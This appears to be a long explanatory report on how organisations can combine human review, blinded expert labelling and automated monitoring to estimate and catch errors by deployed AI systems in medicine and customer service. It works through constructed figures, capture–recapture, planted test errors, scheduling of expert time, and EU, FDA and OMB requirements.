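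Cases can't show how common these errors are, because nobody knows how many similar ones the other methods caught. Published cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail, but did so because of the scope and complexity of the faults. Companies have the strongest reason to explain a problem when customers have already noticed it, so published cases favour problems that users found after tests missed them.

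Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's systems develop 100 faults in a year. Tests catch 90 of them before release, users discover eight, and nobody discovers the other two, so those two can't appear in any published account. The company publishes accounts of the three worst faults that users found. Someone who read only these would conclude that users are better at finding faults than tests are, although the tests found more than ten times as many.

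The same selection may explain why monitoring is largely missing from the published cases. If an alarm leads an engineer to reverse a bad update within minutes, there is little to explain to the public. Research journals also select cases, but in a different way. A study that finds a widely used product works badly is more likely to attract attention than one that confirms it works. To compare the methods fairly, an organisation has to apply them to the same cases and record what each one finds, including faults that never reach a user.

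## Combining the methods to find and count missed errors

An organisation that runs all three methods on the same cases can compare what each one catches. The hours in this table come from the constructed example, at two minutes per review and five per label.

| | Human review | Blinded mandatory evaluation | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it see? | The output, and often the patient or customer behind it | A sample that includes cases nobody flagged | Nearly every input, output or action |
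| When? | Often before the output takes effect | Days to months afterwards | From seconds to months afterwards, depending on the signal |
| What does it cost? | 333 hours a week for 10,000 cases | 82 hours for 980 labels | Software, plus expert time spent on false alarms |
| What is its main blind spot? | Plausible errors, especially where the AI persuades the reviewer | Rare errors, changes between tests and failures outside the criteria | Errors that leave the tracked signals unchanged, such as many omissions |

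Hospitals face similar trade-offs when they look for harm from drugs. According to *A Narrative Review of Adverse Event Detection, Monitoring, and Prevention*, voluntary reports take little effort but reveal the fewest errors. Reading patients' charts is more systematic but slow, and automated surveillance picks up many events that the other methods miss.

### How much the catches overlap

In the constructed example, reviewers catch 40 of the week's 100 wrong outputs and monitoring catches 50. The number that both miss depends on how many of their catches are the same errors:

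| | Both catch | At least one catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catches never overlap | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| The catches are independent | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Review catches only what monitoring also catches | 40 | 50 | 50 |

A manager choosing a second method to use alongside monitoring should ask which errors it catches as well as how many. A method that catches 20 errors that monitoring misses adds more than one that catches 40 errors that monitoring already catches.

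Experiments suggest that different AI reviewers of scientific papers catch different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to leading language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, created by deleting information. Another AI system of the same kind would probably catch few of them. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the combined list may also contain many of those.

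People and AI systems may differ even more. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and AI systems flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. However, a flagged paragraph does not necessarily contain an error, and the two groups may have been looking for different things.

The same doubt applies to medical studies. Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008), in *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, worked with five doctors and compared five ways of finding harm to patients, including a patient survey, doctors' reports and a random sample of medical records. The methods found 68 events, none of which was found by more than one method. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a larger hospital study, found adverse events in the records of 441 patients, while incident reports, complaints and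 claims concerned 348 patients. Only 16 patients were in both groups. Staff and patients evidently reported many problems that the record review did not count as adverse events.

### Labelling the cases that nobody flagged

Experts can estimate how many errors both methods miss by labeling a random sample of unflagged cases without seeing the AI's answers. Suppose review and monitoring together flag about 800 of the week's 10,000 cases, mostly by mistake, leaving about 9,200 unflagged. A sample of 980 unflagged cases will include about 3 with errors on average if 30 of the 9,200 contain errors, and about 5 if 50 do.

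An organisation can't reliably distinguish these situations from one sample. Suppose it concluded that there were 30 missed errors if it found three or fewer in the sample, and 50 if it found four or more. It would be wrong about 40% of the time if the true number was 30 and about 20% of the time if it was 50. It would need about 6,400 labels, or about 530 hours of work, to distinguish the two, according to the sample-size formula for detecting a change from a known rate.

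The organisation therefore has to pool results over time. At 980 labels a quarter, reaching 6,400 would take more than a year and a half. Pooling also hides changes. If an update doubles the number of missed errors halfway through, the pooled figure will be between the old rate and the new one.

The sample also makes it possible to estimate the total number of errors:

- total errors = confirmed errors among flagged cases + unflagged cases × (errors in the sample ÷ labels in the sample)

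Suppose experts confirm 70 errors among the flagged cases and find 3 in the sample of 980 unflagged ones. The estimated total is 70 + 9,200 × 3 ÷ 980, or about 98 errors. Reviewers caught 40 of these, so their estimated catch rate is 41%. But 3 errors in the sample are consistent with about 6 to 82 errors among all 9,200 unflagged cases, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 26% to 53%.

The organisation should mix flagged and unflagged cases in one queue to keep the labelling blind. Labelling all 800 flagged cases would take another 67 hours, but a random sample of them would be enough.

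### Estimating missed errors from the overlap

Capture–recapture takes less work because it estimates the total using only the errors that the methods have already caught. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who independently applied it to waterfowl in 1930. A biologist marks and releases a batch of fish, then later catches a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish.

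For errors, the formula is:

- estimated total = errors that review catches × errors that monitoring catches ÷ errors that both catch

With an overlap of 20, this gives 40 × 50 ÷ 20, or 100 errors, which is correct. Reviewers caught 20 of the 50 errors that monitoring found, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of all errors, the 40 they caught imply a total of 100.

The calculation underestimates the total when both methods catch the same easy errors. With an overlap of 35, it gives 40 × 50 ÷ 35, or about 57. The two methods have found 55 different errors, so the manager would believe that two remain when there are 45.

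This can happen even if neither method influences the other. Suppose half of the 100 errors are easy to catch and half are hard. Reviewers catch 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, while monitoring catches 90% and 10%. Reviewers still catch 40 errors and monitoring still catches 50, but 32 of those are the same errors, so the estimate falls to 63.

Estimates can also be seriously wrong when one source refers cases directly to another, as Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) show in *Recapture or Precapture?*. Suppose monitoring alerts reviewers to the 50 errors it found, and reviewers confirm 40 of them and find 20 others without help. The formula gives 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75 errors, because it treats the confirmed alerts as independent discoveries. To avoid this, the organisation can credit reviewers only with errors they recorded before seeing an alert.

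A third source can help detect such dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources for capture–recapture, but found only one study that used three. In its example of dependence, the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the same people who report the case to other registers, a situation that people running AI oversight would recognize.

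The sources must also record the same kind of event. For the hospital study with 441 and 348 patients and an overlap of 16, the formula gives almost 9,600 harmed patients. That number means very little if many of the reports were about something other than an adverse event.

Random sampling avoids the bias from easy errors because chance decides which cases enter the sample. If experts find 10 errors in a random sample of all cases, and reviewers had caught 4 of them, the estimated catch rate is 40%, regardless of what monitoring caught. The estimate is imprecise with only 10 errors, and it leaves out any error the experts can't recognise. Capture–recapture is more useful as a rough check between samples. If it gives a high estimate, that is a reason to look for more errors, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few were missed.

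### How one method's findings improve the others

Suppose a doctor notices that an AI scribe has left out an instruction to seek emergency care. One report can't establish how common the problem is, so the hospital can add the instruction to the criteria for its next blinded test, which will measure how often the scribe omits it. The hospital can also have software check new notes for the instruction instead of waiting for another doctor to notice an omission.

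Suppose monitoring raises an alarm because notes from one clinic have become shorter. The hospital draws an extra blinded sample from that clinic, mixes it with notes from elsewhere and reports the result separately from that of the routine random sample. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that an alarm should prompt a review of the judge, its criteria and the mix of cases, as well as the clinical AI.

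After each routine test, the hospital compares the errors in the random sample with the records from human review and monitoring. This shows what share of the errors each method caught and what kinds it missed. If monitoring missed every omission, engineers can change its rules or its judge and test the change on new cases.

Luo and Gao describe a loop like this for customer-service agents. When the AI judge and the human reviewers disagree, staff don't assume that either is right, and may correct a label, clarify the guidelines or improve the judge. Over four and a half months, the judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate rose by 0.55 for failures caused by the agent. For the human reviewers, the same measure rose by 0.11 to 0.16, depending on the type of result. Both then levelled off for about ten weeks. New guidelines, training and versions of the judge were all introduced during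 the period of improvement, so the study can't establish which of them helped.

If this exchange leads everyone to learn from the same reports and use the same criteria, they may start to miss the same errors. Reviewers should therefore still be able to report a problem that fits none of the criteria, as the doctor did with the missing instruction.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Estimating reviewers' catch rate from blinded labels is slow when errors are rare. It is quicker to plant errors in the material they review and count how many they notice. Luo and Gao do this by adding unannounced test conversations to the reviewers' queue. Regular testing on known cases led them to reassign reviewers more than 70 times.

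Airports have the most data on this approach. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. When officers found fewer than 90% of the planted threats, about 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory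 retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

Planted images also predicted performance with real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and officers found 79% of the items. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But officers detected a larger share of planted threats than of real test objects, so their scores on planted images overstated the share of real threats they would find. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

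Some planted images are too easy because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had officers rate a sample of them. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, about a third looked unrealistic. Officers' scores also rose over the four years, either because the officers improved or because they had begun to recognise the images.

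In the constructed example, an organisation could plant 100 errors among the 10,000 weekly cases. If reviewers caught 40, their catch rate for planted errors would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. Planting errors would give a result much sooner than blinded labels would. Judging individual reviewers would take longer, because each of ten reviewers would see only ten planted errors a week. If the planted errors were easier to catch than real ones, as at the airport, the catch rate for real errors would be below 40%.

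Planting errors also changes how people search. People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. Planted targets helped them find more of the real ones, and in one experiment the detection rate rose from 68% to 76%.

In another experiment, students searched for Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were the same letter, they got better at finding real examples of that letter but not the other. If this holds for medical scans, planting only large bleeds would not help radiologists find small ones and would make their catch rate look higher than it is. A good set of planted errors should include subtle errors, omissions and recent failures.

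In medicine, the software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it. The tests also take up reviewers' time. But the alternative, a checklist, may reveal little about whether review works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a checklist can confirm that reviewers have had training and have a stop button, but not that they notice wrong outputs.

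### Errors on which the reviewer and the AI agree

Checking disagreements between reviewers and the AI is an efficient way to find errors, but it finds only those that reviewers have already caught. In the constructed example, an expert who checks only overrides will find about 20 times as many errors per label as one who checks only accepted outputs. But the overrides contain only 40 of the 100 errors, so this expert will miss the 60 among the accepted outputs.

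Agreement between the reviewer and the AI is especially weak evidence when the reviewer has followed the AI's wrong advice or both have overlooked a faint bleed. Monitoring can catch some of these errors, but if it catches errors independently of the reviewers, 30 of the 60 will still go unflagged.

Adding more AI judges may not help much, because models from different developers can make the same mistakes. In the pediatric evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues discuss, the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. If a hospital sent a doctor only the answers the judges disagreed on, the doctor would not see those that all the judges had wrongly passed.

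A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. In a hypothetical example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge reviews 100 notes, passes five unsafe ones and wrongly fails five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians on 90. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them, or 90%, but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none.

Reviewing disagreements first still makes sense when the aim is to repair known weaknesses. Ye and colleagues used an inexpensive automated audit to check whether a medical test had enough wrong labels to justify further work before asking physicians to check the most disputed labels. But an organisation that wants to know how many errors remain also has to label a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

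### Results from combined schemes

Luo and Gao's study comes closest to a direct comparison between combined and single methods. Combining an AI judge with human reviewers gave the most accurate results for both agents. They report precision, recall and accuracy for completed tasks, and from these figures one can calculate approximately how well each approach caught failed tasks:

| | Judge alone | Reviewers alone | Combined |
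|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: catch rate for failed tasks | 87% | 65% | 85% |
| First agent: completed tasks wrongly called failures | 46% | 27% | 23% |
| Second agent: catch rate for failed tasks | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| Second agent: completed tasks wrongly called failures | 31% | 49% | 29% |

For the first agent, the combined procedure halved the judge's false alarms but caught no more failures. For the second, it caught more failures than the judge and raised far fewer false alarms than the reviewers. These differences could easily be due to chance. The first agent's figures are consistent with a sample of only 78 conversations, in which the judge would have caught 45 of 52 failures and the combined procedure 44.

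Other experiments test only parts of a combined scheme, such as the trial that gave physicians a traffic-light signal based on three other models. No published trial seems to compare an organisation that uses all three methods with one that uses only one. The case for combining them therefore rests mostly on separate evidence about what each method misses and on calculations about overlap between the methods.

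### Whether extra checks make people less careful

If inspectors each find 70% of defects and work independently, two should find 91% between them and three should find 97%. This arithmetic assumes that adding a check doesn't make the existing ones worse. But people who know that someone else is checking the same thing may put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

This can happen when the other inspector is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others saw boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects but missed five near the end. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

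Students in both groups searched almost all of each board and said they had tried hard. The groups probably differed in how much attention they paid, which a manager could not have seen from their working time.

If the students kept the robot's correct marks, the robot and the student together still missed fewer than two defects on average. Students working alone would have missed about 15 of the 96 if they had found the other defects as often as they found those five. The extra check probably improved the overall result, even though it made people less careful.

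Experiments with two human inspectors mostly support the same conclusion. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared people who searched images alone with pairs who searched them one after the other. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, there was no sign of loafing, and the pairs found more targets but also raised more false alarms than people working alone. When the second person could see the marks, they searched for less time than the first, but the pairs still found more targets than individuals.

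Other results are less encouraging. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals, and a chemical plant simulation in which each person in a pair checked so much less that the pair together checked no more of the automated decisions than one person working alone. Both people worked at the same time in these experiments, which may have made it easier to leave the checking to the other person, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

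The total number of missed errors can fall while one kind of error becomes more likely to get through. Suppose monitoring catches 50 of the 100 weekly errors in the constructed example and cannot detect the other 50. Reviewers used to catch 40% of each kind, but now catch only 20% because they trust the software. Together, the two methods miss 40 errors a week, down from the 60 that reviewers missed before monitoring began. But all 40 are of the kind monitoring cannot detect, and reviewers working alone missed only 30 of those.

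An organisation can look for this effect by planting errors that monitoring can't detect, before and after introducing the software. If reviewers miss more of them afterwards, the organisation can have reviewers record their judgment before they see whether monitoring has raised an alarm.

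## Setting the schedule, dividing expert time and meeting legal duties

An expert who spends an hour labelling last month's cases can't spend it reviewing today's. Most organisations have too few expert hours to cover every task, so they have to decide how valuable each task is and when to stop giving it more hours.

### What an hour of expert time buys

In the constructed example, reviewers spend two minutes on each case, and labelling takes five. Suppose that monitoring flags 500 of the week's 10,000 cases, including 50 of the 100 wrong outputs, and that experts need five minutes to check each flag. Suppose also that reviewers catch 40% of errors in routine and difficult cases alike. An hour then buys the following:

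| Use of the hour | Cases examined | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing routine cases | 30 | 0.06 |
| Reviewing difficult cases | 30 | 0.66 |
| Labelling a random sample blind | 12 | 0.12 |
| Checking cases that monitoring flagged | 12 | 1.2 |

Checking flagged cases finds the most errors, but there are only enough flagged cases for 42 hours of checking a week. Reviewers may also have already caught some of the same errors. If they have caught 20 of the 50 errors in a week's flagged cases, checking those cases finds only 0.7 new errors an hour.

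Averaged across routine and difficult cases, an hour of review catches 0.12 errors, which happens to be the same rate as for blind labelling. But review can stop an error in time, while blind labels help to measure the error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### When to move the next hour

Routine cases take up 300 of the 333 hours of weekly review and yield only 18 of the 40 errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers checked only a random half of the routine cases, they would save 150 hours a week and make about 134 fewer mistaken overrides, but they would let nine more errors through. This is probably worthwhile for a tool that sorts customer emails but not for one that clears cancer scans.

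Schedulers therefore have to weigh the number of errors caught against the harm each one does. An hour on difficult cases catches 11 times as many errors as an hour on routine ones. If an error in a routine case did more than 11 times as much harm as one in a difficult case, the hour would be better spent on routine cases.

Blind labelling has to be justified differently, because most of its value comes from what the organisation does with the result. A test with 980 labels takes 82 hours, in which reviewers would otherwise have caught about 10 errors. If the system's error rate has doubled and would stay that way for another quarter without the test, the system would make 1,300 extra errors, of which reviewers would miss 780. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the change, followed by an immediate repair, would prevent about 620 of those missed errors on average. If the chance of such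 a doubling is above about 1.6%, the test would therefore prevent more errors on average than reviewers would have caught in the same 82 hours.

Real repairs take time, so the threshold should be somewhat higher. It is still low enough to justify moving 82 hours a quarter out of a review programme that uses more than 4,000.

A second test of the same size is harder to justify. It would narrow the margin of error from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.4. If the organisation would keep using the system at either end of the range, the hours are better spent elsewhere. Some labelling should always continue, though, because without it the organisation would have no reliable way to notice that reviewers had become less attentive.

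When monitoring raises an alarm about a trend, staff should spend the first hour on easily checked explanations, such as a holiday, a new scanner or a change in how the hospital sends images to the AI. Engineers can often check these without a doctor. If the alarm remains unexplained, the next step is a blinded sample, which by the same calculation is worthwhile even if most alarms are false.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

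If the error rate doubles at a random moment between two quarterly tests, the next test comes 6.5 weeks later on average, after 650 extra wrong outputs. In the worst case, it comes 13 weeks later, after 1,300 extra wrong outputs.

This assumes that the next test detects the change. With an 80% chance of detection, some doublings go unnoticed until a later test:

- average delay = interval ÷ 2 + interval × (chance of missing the change ÷ chance of detecting it)

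For a quarterly test, this gives 6.5 + 13 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8), or nearly 10 weeks. The test must draw its cases from the latest week or two, because a sample from the whole quarter would mix cases from before and after the change and make the increase look smaller. One expert working full time needs two weeks to label 980 cases, and that delay adds 200 extra errors.

The organisation could instead spread the 980 labels over the quarter, at about 75 a week. This would take just over six hours a week, but a week with no errors would be weak evidence that the error rate is low. A week's sample has a 47% chance of containing no errors if the error rate is 1%, and a 22% chance if it is 2%.

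A large change is much easier to detect. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, a weekly sample would contain seven or eight errors on average. An alarm set at four errors would go off in the first full week 95% of the time. With a quarterly test, the problem would go undetected for 6.5 weeks on average, producing 900 extra wrong outputs a week.

For a doubling, however, the same alarm is slow, and a cumulative-sum chart does better. The chart in this table has an allowance of one error a week and raises an alarm when the total reaches five:

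| How the 980 labels are used | Average delay, rise to 2% | Average delay, rise to 10% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test a quarter | 10 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 320 weeks |
| 75 a week, each week judged alone | 16 weeks | 1 week | 145 weeks |
| 75 a week, cumulative-sum chart | 10 weeks | 1 week | 150 weeks |

With the chart, weekly labelling detects a doubling of the error rate about as fast as the quarterly test does, and detects a large change much faster. It also gives about twice as many false alarms, but about one every three years is tolerable. These figures assume that experts recognise every error and that the usual error rate is known.

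### Fixed, rolling and triggered schedules

A fixed schedule, such as one test each quarter, is easy to plan and enforce. But its dates are predictable, so a department that wants a good result can be more careful in the weeks the test covers. Drawing the cases from unannounced weeks reduces this risk.

With a rolling schedule, experts label a small random sample every week. This fits more easily around their other work and gives them less time to tire in each session. The organisation can pool the latest 13 weeks for a more precise estimate, but the pooled estimate responds slowly to changes in the true rate. Four weeks after the true rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the estimate would be about 1.3% on average.

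A triggered schedule starts a test after an event such as a software update, an alarm or a serious complaint. It directs labelling to where problems are likely, but it fails if nobody notices the trigger. A gradual change in the patients may have no obvious start, and a vendor may not announce an update.

The most sensible arrangement is to label a rolling random sample and reserve some expert hours for testing after an update or alarm. An organisation with 163 expert hours a quarter could use half for 75 labels a week and keep the other half for one full test. If neither an update nor an alarm occurs, the reserve can go to a subgroup that the random sample barely covers, such as children. This split is based on the arithmetic and the weaknesses of each schedule, and no trial appears to have compared such schedules.

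### When to test more

A software update is the clearest reason for an extra test, because the organisation knows when the risk begins. The organisation can also limit the damage by introducing the new version gradually. If the new version first handles 10% of the constructed system's cases, it produces 1,000 outputs a week, enough for a 980-label test. If the update doubled the error rate, it would then cause 10 extra wrong outputs in the first week instead of 100.

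New equipment is also a reason to recheck an AI. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) suggested doing so after any change in hardware or software. They also wanted much more regular monitoring for critical uses, such as stroke care.

A hospital that has just adopted an AI system has no error rate of its own to compare later results with. The vendor's error rate may come from different patients or scanners, so the hospital needs a blinded sample of its own cases early. If it can first run the AI without showing anyone the results, experts can label the sample before a wrong output affects a patient.

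Where harm would be severe or irreversible, any additional expert time should go to reviewing outputs before they take effect, because someone may already have acted on an error by the time even a weekly test finds it. The reviewer could be a second person who records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. The organisation still needs blinded tests and planted errors to check whether this review works. Where people can easily correct a mistake later, it can rely more on checking samples.

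### What hospitals do in practice

Few hospitals seem to run anything this elaborate. Chow and colleagues spoke to 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, usually in an initial evaluation rather than continuously. Only one participant described software that extracted diagnoses from the reports automatically.

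The main obstacle was a lack of time and resources. One radiologist had done the work without pay or any recognition of the time it took. Another said that the vendor had neither suggested how to do the monitoring nor set up a way to give feedback. Some hospitals gave radiologists a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but one participant objected that this was "alert reporting" and not monitoring, because some people click and others don't.

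Comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports counts as a blinded test only if the radiologists wrote those reports without seeing the AI's output. A department could therefore use reports from a period when the AI ran in the background.

Chow and colleagues chose radiologists with an interest in AI, and 20 of the 36 they approached declined or did not reply, so the interviews are not a representative survey. Ordinary departments may well do less than theirs. The interviews are also more than two years old, and hospitals whose projects were then in validation may have started monitoring since.

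Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has one of the best-documented programmes. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how its radiology department follows 17 algorithms that it developed itself and that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Monitoring began in earnest in spring 2024 and works on three timescales:

| Interval | What staff or software check | What they found |
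|---|---|---|
| Daily | Technical failures, memory use and error reports from users | Individual faults that need a quick repair |
| Weekly | Number of runs, failures, drift and users' responses | Two algorithms that had stopped receiving images, and a user who had accepted results by mistake |
| Yearly | All data on each algorithm, with feedback from its users | The cause of repeated failures on images from new scanners |

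One of the two algorithms had stopped receiving images because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan. Before the programme began, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves, which delayed their work. A weekly count of how many times each algorithm runs needs no expert labels, so it is a very easy way to catch a complete failure.

The scanner problem took longer to identify. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and each error report seemed to describe a different problem. In the 2024 annual review, staff compared the failures and found that the new scanners often produced images that were too large or too finely sliced. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The monthly failure rate had been rising for much of 2024, so staff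 might have found the cause earlier if a set failure rate had triggered a review.

Most of these discoveries concern algorithms that did not run or produced no output. Cook and colleagues rely mainly on users to catch outputs that are plausible but wrong. Radiologists can formally accept, reject or send back the results of four algorithms, and for three others staff keep the corrected outlines and compare them with the AI's. The corrections in this human review start from the AI's own answer. Volunteers test each algorithm before its full release, but the programme as described has no scheduled blinded labelling afterwards. Adding blinded labelling of a small rolling sample would be useful, at least for the algorithms whose measurements go into patients' records.

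### Questions that NIST leaves open

NIST's 2026 study of monitoring sets no official test interval. Rao and colleagues list the right cadence among the field's open questions. Workshop participants asked whether time, events or both should determine it, and how often an organisation should re-evaluate a model. Berglund, whom the study cites, also asks what should trigger a new evaluation and when re-evaluation should stop.

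Workshop participants also asked how to reduce the burden on users, who often have to check that a system is behaving as expected. One participant warned that people would ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. More requests for feedback may therefore use up reviewers' attention without improving the estimate of the error rate.

The balance between automated and human checks is just as unsettled. Participants noted that human checking raises costs and is hard to scale when a system spreads quickly. Some were also unsure what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly. Medicine has the same gap. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring after release, but methods and thresholds for action were poorly standardised.

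An organisation therefore has to set its own interval, and it can start from the largest number of extra errors it will accept. If the constructed system's owner will tolerate at most 500 extra wrong outputs after a doubling, the tests can't be more than five weeks apart, even if each test is certain to detect the change.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, directly affect the choice of methods. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and tools for hiring or credit scoring.

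Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most systems, the article does not require anyone to review every output. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not require blinding, because those people may see the match before they judge it.

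Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. The article sets no interval for tests and no minimum catch rate for reviewers.

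Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written monitoring plan. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Automated monitoring is an obvious way to collect much of this data, but providers could also use complaints, audits or blinded tests.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

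Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older, unchanged system without ever coming under Article 26.

The duty in Article 14 may also become narrower for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit some of the Act's requirements there, including Article 14 but not Articles 26 and 72.

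The starting date of Article 72 is less clear. The postponement covers the part of the Act containing Articles 14 and 26, but Article 72 is in a different part. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, says Article 72's duties began on 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. However, the rules defining high-risk systems are in the postponed part, and the exemption for older systems would make little sense if their providers already had to comply. The later dates therefore seem more plausible, though a provider with a product on the market should take legal advice rather than rely on this reading.

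According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers also no longer have to follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans. They can therefore decide whether to include blinded tests and how often to run them. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

### US rules and professional recommendations

In the United States, FDA's main requirements apply to the manufacturers of medical devices, not to the hospitals that choose how to review the devices' outputs. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report to FDA after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. This rule depends on somebody noticing the harm and suspecting the device, so it has the same weaknesses as voluntary error reports.

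Under FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can describe planned updates and the tests for them in advance. As Chow and colleagues explain, once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing submission. Patients may get improvements sooner, but a hospital can no longer rely on new FDA decisions to know when to retest. It should require the vendor to announce each update so that it can test the updated system locally.

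OMB's memorandum for federal agencies requires testing where feasible, but not blinding.

According to Chow and colleagues, radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand recommend in a joint statement that AI models in clinical use be re-evaluated at least once a year, and they prefer continuous real-time monitoring to periodic checks. The recommendation is not legally binding. With only a yearly test, if the constructed system's error rate doubled at a random moment, the next test would be 26 weeks away on average, and the system would produce an average of 2,600 extra wrong outputs before then.

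| Rule or recommendation | Human review | Blinded evaluation | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The design must make it possible | Not required | Overseers must be able to monitor operation |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent people must oversee the system | Not required | Deployers must monitor operation and keep logs |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Can supply data | Can supply data, but not required | Performance data required, method left open |
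| FDA's reporting rule | Reports of serious harm required | Not required | Not required |
| OMB's memorandum | Periodic review required where feasible | Testing required where feasible, blinding not required | Required, in a broad sense of monitoring |
| Radiology societies | Compatible with the yearly check | Yearly re-evaluation recommended, blinding not specified | Preferred |

None of these rules requires experts to label cases without seeing the AI's answer. A hospital could appoint trained reviewers, keep its logs and follow the provider's instructions without learning how many errors its reviewers miss. To find out, it can make blinded tests a condition of buying a system. Providers can also write such tests into their monitoring plans, which Article 72 makes part of the technical documentation that regulators can inspect.
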